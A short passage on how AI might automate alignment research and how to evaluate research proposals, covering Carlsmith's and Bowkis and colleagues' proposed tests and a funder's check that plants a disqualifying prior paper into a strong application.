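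Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that AI can first automate the experimental part of alignment research, and that this work can then improve the evaluation of the conceptual part. One experiment he proposes would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. Another would hide mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helped people find them.

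Bowkis and colleagues also recommend testing on research completed after a model's training data ends, but they are less confident that success on checkable tasks will carry over to harder ones. Nobody can measure directly whether it does without a way to evaluate the harder tasks. They note that science has corrected its errors best where hypotheses are easy to test, and that in alignment a mistaken judgement could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

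The funder could still use hidden mistakes as an easy way to check evaluators against part of what it means by importance. A researcher could take a strong application and add to its background material a published paper that already answers the main question, while leaving all forty milestones in place. The project would then have lost most of its value, and nobody would need to wait ten years to know that. An evaluator that scored both versions about equally would be giving too little weight to importance. The test works only for losses of importance that people can already recognise, so it wouldn't show whether the evaluator could spot a valuable question that nearly everyone else had overlooked.
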